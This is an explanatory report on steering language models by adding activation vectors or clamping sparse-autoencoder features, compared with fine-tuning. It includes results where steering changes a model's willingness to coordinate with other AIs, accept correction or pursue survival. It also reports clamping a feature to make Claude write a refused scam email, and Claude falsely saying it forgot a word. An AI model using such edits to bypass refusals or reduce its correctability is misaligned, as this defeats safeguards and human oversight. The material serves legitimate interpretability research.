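# Controlling language model behaviour without training: steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features compared with fine-tuning

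## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text. Developers and researchers often want to change how a model behaves, for example to make it flatter its users less or refuse dangerous requests more often. They can do this by prompting, fine-tuning or steering. Prompting changes the text that goes into the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Steering edits the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes between input and output, and leaves the input text and the weights unchanged. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering, which earlier researchers had mostly used to study models, should also be treated as a way of adapting them, alongside prompting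 and fine-tuning. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works as well as the other two.

### From tokens to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. Both models are of a size common in this research.

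A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that at any depth the vector equals the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer contributes twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

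$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this. If an experimenter adds a vector after layer 13, it reaches the later layers just as a layer's own contribution would.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If $y_z$ is the logit of token $z$, its probability is

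$$p(z) = \frac{e^{y_z}}{\sum_{z'} e^{y_{z'}}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last logit to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the first two tokens become less likely although their logits have not changed. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. An edit to the activations that stays in place during generation therefore acts on every new token, and each token it alters becomes part of the input for the next.

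Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the basic edit as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Both parts of every layer normalise the stream before using it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation it is added to. Typical activation lengths differ between layers and between models, so $\alpha$ means little by itself. Raj therefore also reports a relative strength, $\eta$, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical activation length at that layer. For example, if the typical activation length is 50 and the added vector has length 10, $\eta$ is 0.2.

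### What each method needs, and what "training-free" covers

Prompting needs only a way to send text to the model. Steering needs access to the activations while the model runs, which in practice means having the weights or the cooperation of whoever hosts them. In return, an operator can vary the strength of a behaviour continuously. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, note that prompting has no explicit way to do this, and that fine-tuning needs extra training and changes to the weights. An operator can also switch steering off between requests. Undoing full fine-tuning means restoring a saved copy of the old weights, though a small trained add-on such as LoRA is easier to detach.

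This report focuses on two kinds of steering. The first adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. This direction is usually a difference of means, the average activation on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. The second clamps a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which means holding it at a chosen value whatever the input. An SAE is a separate network that represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

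Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features both count as training-free because neither method updates the model's weights or uses gradient descent to fit the edit to the target behaviour. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts numbers a little in whichever direction reduces the error. The two methods require very different amounts of resources.

Computing a difference of means requires only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model on text, with the activations saved. Raj uses between 204 and 900 contrasting examples per behaviour to compute vectors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, use 144 examples per concept and put the cost of generating each example at less than $0.00006, or under a cent for the whole set.

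Training an SAE, by contrast, takes a lot of compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of stored activations. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Clamping still counts as training-free because the SAE is not trained for any particular behaviour. It is trained once to reconstruct activations, and anyone can then search its dictionary for a feature to clamp. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models for the same kind of reuse. The label "training-free" is a little generous, because if a model has no published SAE, someone has to train one first.

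"Training-free" methods still need tuning, because someone has to choose a layer and a strength. Raj tries every layer at $\alpha = +1$ and $\alpha = -1$, then tests nine strengths at each of the nine layers around the best one. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for every concept. These searches don't use gradient descent, but they do require labelled examples and computing time.

A learned intervention does not count as training-free, even though it can look identical at run time. The "supervised steering vector" that Wu and colleagues test is added to the activations of a frozen model, but gradient descent has chosen its values to make the desired responses more probable. Researchers classify such methods differently. Wu and colleagues include LoReFT, which learns an edit to the activations confined to a few directions, among their fine-tuning baselines, while Yang and colleagues include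 it among steering methods. A conclusion about whether steering matches fine-tuning can therefore depend on how LoReFT is classified.

### Efficacy, capability loss and precision

Efficacy, capability loss and precision are separate measures of an intervention on a model. Efficacy is how much the intended behaviour changes. Capability loss is the drop in performance on tasks unrelated to that behaviour. Precision is the degree to which the intervention changes only the intended behaviour. For example, if an intervention meant to reduce flattery leaves the model flattering as much as before, its efficacy is low. If the model starts making arithmetic mistakes, that is capability loss. If its arithmetic is unaffected but it starts refusing harmless requests, the intervention lacks precision.

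Authors divide these categories differently. Ostermann and colleagues call precision "specificity" and count damage to general ability as a failure of specificity. Yang and colleagues use "side effects" for all unintended changes, including changes in fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

The usual tests are these:

- A judge model's rating: a second language model reads each response and marks it against written criteria, for instance from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 4.
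- MMLU: multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, scored by the percentage correct.
- GSM8K: school-level mathematics word problems, which the model usually has to work through in writing, so that one slip can spoil the answer.
- Perplexity: a measure of how little probability the model gives to the actual next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better.

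The judge's rating mostly measures efficacy and writing quality, and the other three measure capability loss. Losses on MMLU and GSM8K are given in percentage points of accuracy, so a drop from 60% to 57% is a loss of three points, although it is a twentieth of the model's original accuracy.

Precision has no standard test of its own. The direct approach is to steer one behaviour and measure the effect on many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does this for 67 behaviours on three models and finds that the effects are often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A can strengthen B while steering B weakens A. A test of only two or three hand-picked side effects can easily miss this.

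Measured efficacy depends on whether the model has to choose an answer or write one. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter offers two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and compares their logits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the basic design, which runs each prompt with and without steering and measures the difference. Raj applies softmax to the two answers alone and averages over the questions. If the logits are 1 for the answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for the other, the first has a probability of 0.73. If steering raises its logit to 2, the probability becomes 0.88, a gain of 0.15. This test takes little compute and is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive, since it counts the gain even though the model already favoured that answer.

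Open-ended text is closer to how people use models, and it exposes faults that two-option multiple-choice questions cannot, such as a response that never ends. However, a judge must rate the text, and its ratings may be wrong. Raj hid from the judge which responses came from steered models but did not check its ratings against human ones. The two kinds of test can also give different results. In Raj's open-ended test, which used settings selected on multiple-choice questions, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination rating, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Multiple-choice results alone are therefore weak evidence of what a steered model will write.

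### One score for the whole response

Much of the argument over steering refers to AxBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same 500 concepts. The model receives an ordinary instruction, and the method under test has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the response. A judge model then gives three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2: how well the response incorporates the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

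$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The harmonic mean penalises a single low rating much more than an ordinary average would. If strong steering produces fluent prose about the bridge that ignores the question, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, the ordinary average is 1.33 and the harmonic mean is 0. Steering that is too strong typically fails this way. Wu and colleagues found that the instruction rating fell steadily as strength increased, for every steering method they tried. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also reports that steered models often stray from the user's prompt, and that coherence fell to 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering that is too weak also scores 0 if it produces a fluent and relevant answer with no trace of the concept. A method scores well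 only if, at some strength, the concept appears and the answer is still fluent and follows the instruction.

With ratings of 0, 1 or 2, the formula can give a single response a score of only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.5 over many responses therefore means that at least half of them scored 0, not that the typical response was of middling quality.

AxBench's ratings do not test knowledge or arithmetic, so a fluent, relevant answer that mentions the target concept can earn full marks even if it contains a wrong sum. The concepts come from automatic labels for SAE features, which, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A method that can insert a topic may not be able to change a disposition such as flattery.

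Any comparison also depends on how the experimenter chooses the steering strength. For each concept, Wu and colleagues choose the strength with the best overall score on half of the instructions and report the result on the other half. Raj chooses the strength with the largest behavioural effect among those that keep capability loss within a limit of one, three or five points. Yang and colleagues plot efficacy against side effects over a range of strengths, which takes more compute but avoids judging the whole method by one well-chosen setting.

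### The three positions

Supporters of steering vectors hold that if a model already represents a behaviour as a direction in its activations, a few hundred examples are enough to compute that direction, and adding it to the activations is enough to control the behaviour. Supporters of sparse autoencoders think that interpretable features give the finest control, because an operator can see what each feature represents and change it alone. Supporters of fine-tuning and learned interventions argue that reliable behaviour has to be trained in, because only training adjusts the edit according to what the model goes on to write.

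## The case for adding a steering vector

The argument for steering vectors is that a trained model already contains most of what is needed to control it. A model that has learned to continue both flattering and frank text probably represents the two differently, and an operator only has to find that difference. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) conjecture that steering could also bring out abilities that prompts don't reach. They imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Because nothing in its training data is both eloquent and mathematical, perhaps no prompt will produce eloquent mathematics, but editing the activations might bring out both qualities at once.

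### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of work on word vectors, where "queen" minus "king" gives roughly the same result as "woman" minus "man", so the difference can serve as a direction for gender. The early evidence from such analogies was mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

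Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. The first is that when pairs of words differ only in one concept, the differences between their representations lie along a common line. The second is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts whether the concept is present. The third, which steering needs, is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

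They prove that the three fit together at the model's final layer. There the logit of a token $y$ is the dot product $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row in the output matrix. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Adding $c$ times a vector $v$ to $\lambda$ therefore changes the gap between the logits of "queen" and "king" by

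$$c \, v \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If this dot product is positive, "queen" becomes steadily more likely relative to "king" as $c$ grows. If $v$ is also at right angles to the difference between "roi" and "king", the balance between French and English does not change. The vector then changes the gender of the next word without changing its language.

This is a good description of what a steering vector should do, but it doesn't show that a difference of means will do it. The proof covers only the final layer, while steering usually acts on the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending the result to earlier layers. The result also relies on matched word pairs, and many features that researchers steer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite.

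The hypothesis is false if it means that every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature and dataset each time, and that they distinguish between being able to read a feature from the activations and the model using it to produce its output. Steering provides evidence about use. Turner and colleagues argue in favour of their method that if adding a direction changes the text, the later layers must be using it, at least on the prompts tested.

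*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store linearly, as directions in its activations, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the concepts a model handles, so the directions have to overlap slightly. Steering along one can therefore also shift others a little.

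### Computing and adding the vector

The operator starts with two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They run each example through the model and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. The difference of means is then

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the saved activations with and without the behaviour, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples. When the model answers a new prompt, the operator adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at the chosen tokens. The two sets of examples should differ in the behaviour and as little else as possible. If the flattering examples were also longer than the others, the vector would include a direction for length.

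Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The examples with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1). The examples without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference, $v = (3, -1)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the operator adds (1.5, −0.5), so an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1.5). A negative $\alpha$ would push the activation towards less of the behaviour.

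The same numbers give the relative strength $\eta$. The added vector has length $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.58$. If the typical activation is as long as (2, 2), which is 2.83, then $\eta$ is about 0.56. That is a strong push: Raj used 0.20 to compare the effects of steering at different depths. Raj also rescales the vectors for all behaviours at a layer to the same length $m$ before applying them. With a typical activation length of $r$, the relative strength is

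$$\eta = |\alpha| \frac{m}{r}$$

and one value of $\alpha$ then means the same thing for flattery as for refusal, though only within that layer.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner and colleagues computed a steering vector from only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called the method Activation Addition. Most of their early tests used GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. In one test, they computed a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. When they added it at the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

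Turner and colleagues tested whether adding the vector works the same way as inserting a word into the prompt by comparing it with putting "weddings" in front of the text. Both improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings, with the vector cutting perplexity by 12.5% and the word by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the two work differently, though the experiment covers only one topic in one old model.

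However, whether a single pair of prompts works depends on which prompts are chosen. "Love" minus "Hate" turned hostile continuations into affectionate ones, but "Love" minus a blank prompt had no useful effect. Even when steering worked, it could make the text less fluent. When Turner and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews, steering raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67%, but the text's perplexity, measured with another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

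In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used labelled data to make models more truthful. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from activations whether an answer is true. On LLaMA 7B, the probes were correct about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers, so the activations held information that the model's text did not reflect. Each layer's attention component has several units called heads, and Li and colleagues steered only the 48 whose probes were most accurate.

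The result depended on how the direction was chosen. On a score that requires answers to be both true and informative, the unsteered model got 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the direction from the trained probe 34.8%, and the plain difference of means 42.3%. The difference of means also takes less computation than training a probe, which is a strong point in its favour. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method still needs some training, because it uses trained probes to choose which attention heads to edit.

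In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) turned such experiments into a general programme for reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations. To find a direction, they give the model varied texts, ask it how much of a concept such as honesty each one contains, and fit a linear model to the resulting activations without using labels. They report a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA over the ordinary model, and also apply the approach to emotion, power-seeking and memorised text.

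Contrastive Activation Addition, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), has become the standard form of the method. It uses 290 to 1,000 pairs of prompts per behaviour instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the other answer. The activations come from that final letter. Because the rest of the text is identical, most irrelevant differences cancel out. If the behaviour is sometimes answer A and sometimes answer B, the difference between the letters averages out too.

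Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with the vector subtracted ($\alpha = -1$), absent and added ($\alpha = +1$). The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. For written answers, GPT-4 rated the behaviour from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Written, −1 | Written, 0 | Written, +1 |
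|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy (flattery) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
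| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Some of these effects are large. The probability of choosing to coordinate with other AIs ranged from 0.15 to 0.75 depending on the sign of one added vector. Other effects varied with the test format. Adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic multiple-choice answer slightly less likely, yet it roughly doubled the sycophancy rating of written answers. The refusal vector had a clear effect on multiple-choice answers but none on written ones.

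The original test of whether steering reduced the model's general ability was also fairly weak. Panickssery and colleagues rewrote a sample of MMLU questions to have two options each, and found that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. They describe this as no significant effect, but guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, the worst case, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. Raj later tested the method on held-out questions with explicit limits on capability loss. Other researchers have automated writing the contrasting prompts, as with the "persona vectors" that Taimeskhanov and colleagues use.

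### What the method costs to use

Any machine that can run the model can compute the vector. Panickssery and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics processor for each behaviour, while fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two. Both need little compute at this size, but the difference matters more for large models, because training a model needs much more memory than running it. The method also needs little data. Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 examples were enough to find useful heads and directions, and that truthfulness soon stopped improving as they added more.

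Steering adds very little computation when the model runs. Steering one layer of Llama 2 7B takes 4,096 additions per token, while the model uses billions of weights to process the same token. The vector takes up no space in the prompt. Li and colleagues point out that an operator can remove the extra step by storing a fixed vector in the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. However, the operator can then no longer simply switch the steering off between requests, because it is part of the model.

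An operator who wants two changes can also add two vectors, $\alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$, and set each strength separately, although the two will interfere if their directions overlap. Steering can be combined with prompting too. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that the probability of accepting correction was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with an instruction to be correctable, 0.83 with the vector alone and 0.93 with both.

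Turner and colleagues, who invented the method, doubt that adding a steering vector can teach a model a new skill, and they consider fine-tuning more flexible and better understood.

### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Steering usually works best at a middle layer, but the exact layer depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusing and complying separated suddenly at layer 10, and that steering worked best around layer 13 of 32. The effect dropped steeply from about layer 17, which they suggest is because the model has already used the relevant information by then. Raj found that the best layers were between 11 and 16 in two Llama models and one Mistral model, but between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. A layer chosen for one model family may therefore work less well in another.

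Experiments keep finding the clearest linear directions and the strongest steering in a model's middle layers, but the mathematical arguments for such directions concern the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Part of the pattern could come from how researchers search. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers at a fixed multiplier, and they acknowledge that different layers may need different strengths.

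There are two choices of token, where to read the vector and where to add it. Researchers commonly read it at the last token of each example, because attention has by then gathered information from everything before it. They disagree more about where to add it:

- Turner and colleagues add it at the start of the prompt, over as many tokens as the contrasting prompts contain.
- Panickssery and colleagues add it to every token after the user's prompt.
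- *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every position, prompt included.

Panickssery and colleagues suggest that a smaller, better-chosen set of tokens might allow a stronger push before the text suffers.

Strength is the hardest of the three to set. Turner and colleagues usually searched strengths between 3 and 20, and a wedding vector at 100 produced text that kept mentioning weddings but no longer made sense. Li and colleagues' combined score rose with strength and then fell, and stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but useless. In practice people try a range of values. Raj chooses the layer only by its effect on behaviour, and then uses capability tests when setting the strength.

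A search of this kind gives one value for all prompts, but the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that the best value differs from prompt to prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) explains that a fixed value is crude because it adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present. In the worked example, an activation of (4, 1) already matches the average for the behaviour, and adding $0.5v$ moves it past that average to (5.5, 0.5). The same addition moves an activation of (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.5), only halfway to the average.

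## The case for clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

A difference of means includes whatever differs between two sets of examples, and an operator can compute one only for a behaviour they have already thought of. Supporters of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope to avoid both limits. If an SAE separates each activation into features that each represent one concept, an operator can search the feature labels for a concept, change that feature's value and expect only that concept to change. This requires no contrasting examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) adds that one round of training yields millions of directions, and that finding a useful one typically takes only one or a few prompts.

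They also found a direction few people would have looked for. When they asked Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, which is impossible for a model of this kind. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised that feature's value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Someone building a steering vector for this case would more likely have collected examples of honesty.

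### Superposition

SAEs are a response to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than there are numbers in an activation by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. If so, each number contributes to many features, and reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. The features also interfere with one another, but this does little harm when few are active at once.

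Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model stores three features in it, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the feature along (1, 0) is active, with a value of 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. Now suppose the features along (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are both active with a value of 1. The activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their values.

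An SAE does this on a much larger scale and learns the directions from the activations alone. It can learn them only if most features are inactive on any given token, which is why training rewards sparsity.

### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a value for every feature in the dictionary:

$$z_f = \max(0,\; w_f \cdot x + b_f)$$

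Here $w_f$ is a vector and $b_f$ a number, both learned for feature $f$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_f$, each multiplied by its value, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_f z_f \, d_f$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f \, \|d_f\|$$

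The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is also multiplied by the length of $d_f$, because training could otherwise shrink it to almost nothing by making the values tiny and the directions long. The penalty causes the SAE to systematically underestimate the values of active features. The Gemma Scope SAEs instead penalise the number of active features, and set any value below a learned threshold to zero.

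Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

Training an SAE produces features that have numbers but no names. To label one, researchers usually show a language model the texts on which the feature is most active and ask for a description. Templeton and colleagues tested four features with straightforward labels. They had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations of each feature. The match was good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages, even though the SAE was trained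 only on text. This is good evidence that some features represent a concept and not just a word.

### Clamping, step by step

To clamp feature $f$ to a value $c$, Templeton and colleagues do the following at every token:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and take the activation $x$.
2. Encode it to get the feature values, and decode those to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Compute the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
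4. Replace $z_f$ with $c$ and leave the other values alone.
5. Decode the altered values, add $e$ back, and pass the result to the next layer.

Adding the error back matters because the SAE's reconstruction is incomplete. Without that step, every token would lose the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture, whichever feature the operator had changed. With it, nearly everything cancels. Altering one value changes the reconstruction by $(c - z_f)\,d_f$, so the activation that reaches the next layer is

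$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - z_f)\,d_f + e = x + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

Clamping therefore also adds a direction to the residual stream, but the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already is. The table compares clamping a feature to 30 with always adding the same direction multiplied by 30.

| Feature's value on the token | Amount added by clamping | Result of clamping | Result of adding 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
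| 0 (inactive) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 40 | −10 | 30 | 70 |

Clamping adjusts for how active a feature already is, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is present. The advantage is clearest when an operator wants to remove a behaviour, because clamping a feature to zero changes only the tokens on which it is active, while subtracting a constant changes every token.

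At high strengths, though, the two methods are nearly the same. If $c$ is ten times the feature's highest recorded value, $c - z_f$ is between nine and ten times that value on almost any token. Clamping also isolates the feature less than the arithmetic suggests. Feature directions overlap, so running the edited activation through the encoder again would usually show changes in other features too.

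### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues express clamp values as multiples of the feature's maximum, meaning the highest value they recorded on the SAE's training data. They usually tried multiples between −10 and 10. The encoder never produces a negative value, but an operator can set one, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. These are some of their results:

| Feature | Multiple of maximum | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
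|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3 | Reports an error in correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Ignores a bug and gives the output of the corrected code |
| Functions that add | 5 | Treats a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answers 3 |
| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
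| AI assistant | −2 | Says that it is a person |

The code results are the most impressive, because the feature seems to affect how the model interprets a program and not only which words it uses. But these are selected examples, reported without success rates. Interesting effects typically required clamping a feature to values it never reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features, while clamping raises only one. When a feature was clamped to around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

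Templeton and colleagues also informally compared features with steering vectors. They took seven features that had steered the model successfully and computed a steering vector for each, as a difference of means, from the one or two examples they had used to find the feature. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code, only the feature worked. The comparison favoured features, because it included only ones already known to work. It also used far fewer examples than the hundreds of pairs in Contrastive Activation Addition. The result supports using features when examples are very scarce, but Templeton and colleagues say that steering vectors may do as well or better with more data.

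In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, contrasts the method with prompting and fine-tuning and calls it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That phrase describes the edit fairly but not its effect, since most replies mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant.

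### A reproduction on Llama

Anthropic did not release Claude's weights, so outsiders could not check the demonstration directly. A later open experiment tried to reproduce it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The experimenter chose a feature at layer 15 of 32 that activated on texts clearly about the tower and had a highest recorded activation of 4.77. They first added the feature's direction at a range of strengths on 50 prompts, and a judge model gave the outputs the same three ratings as in AxBench.

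Weak steering had no visible effect. The output began to mention the tower when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer (a relative strength $\eta$ of about 0.5), or roughly twice the feature's maximum. By then, fluency and relevance were falling sharply. With slightly more strength, the output became strings such as "E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower.

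The usable range was narrow and differed between prompts, so no single strength worked for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but at 11 it answered with gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower clearly at 11 and not at all at 8.

The most striking Claude results came from clamping features at five to ten times their maximum, which would mean strengths of about 24 to 48 here. Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and it is unclear why Claude tolerated so much more. The unit may be part of the explanation. Like $\alpha$, a multiple of a feature's maximum does not show how long the added vector is compared with the activation. If a feature is only ever weakly active, even ten times its maximum can be a modest change.

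The experimenter then tried clamping instead of adding, which made the tower appear more often without making the text less fluent, although Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma models. Penalising repeated tokens while sampling less randomly also helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was barely better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant. Even with these changes, simply instructing the model to mention the tower worked much better than steering. The experiment covers only one concept and one model, and the ratings varied widely between prompts, but it suggests that steering is usually harder than it was in the Claude demonstration.

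### Finding a feature that produces the concept

A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it. The effect of clamping the feature can be quite different, because it depends on how later layers respond. For two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active each feature was and how much the prediction changed when they set that feature to zero.

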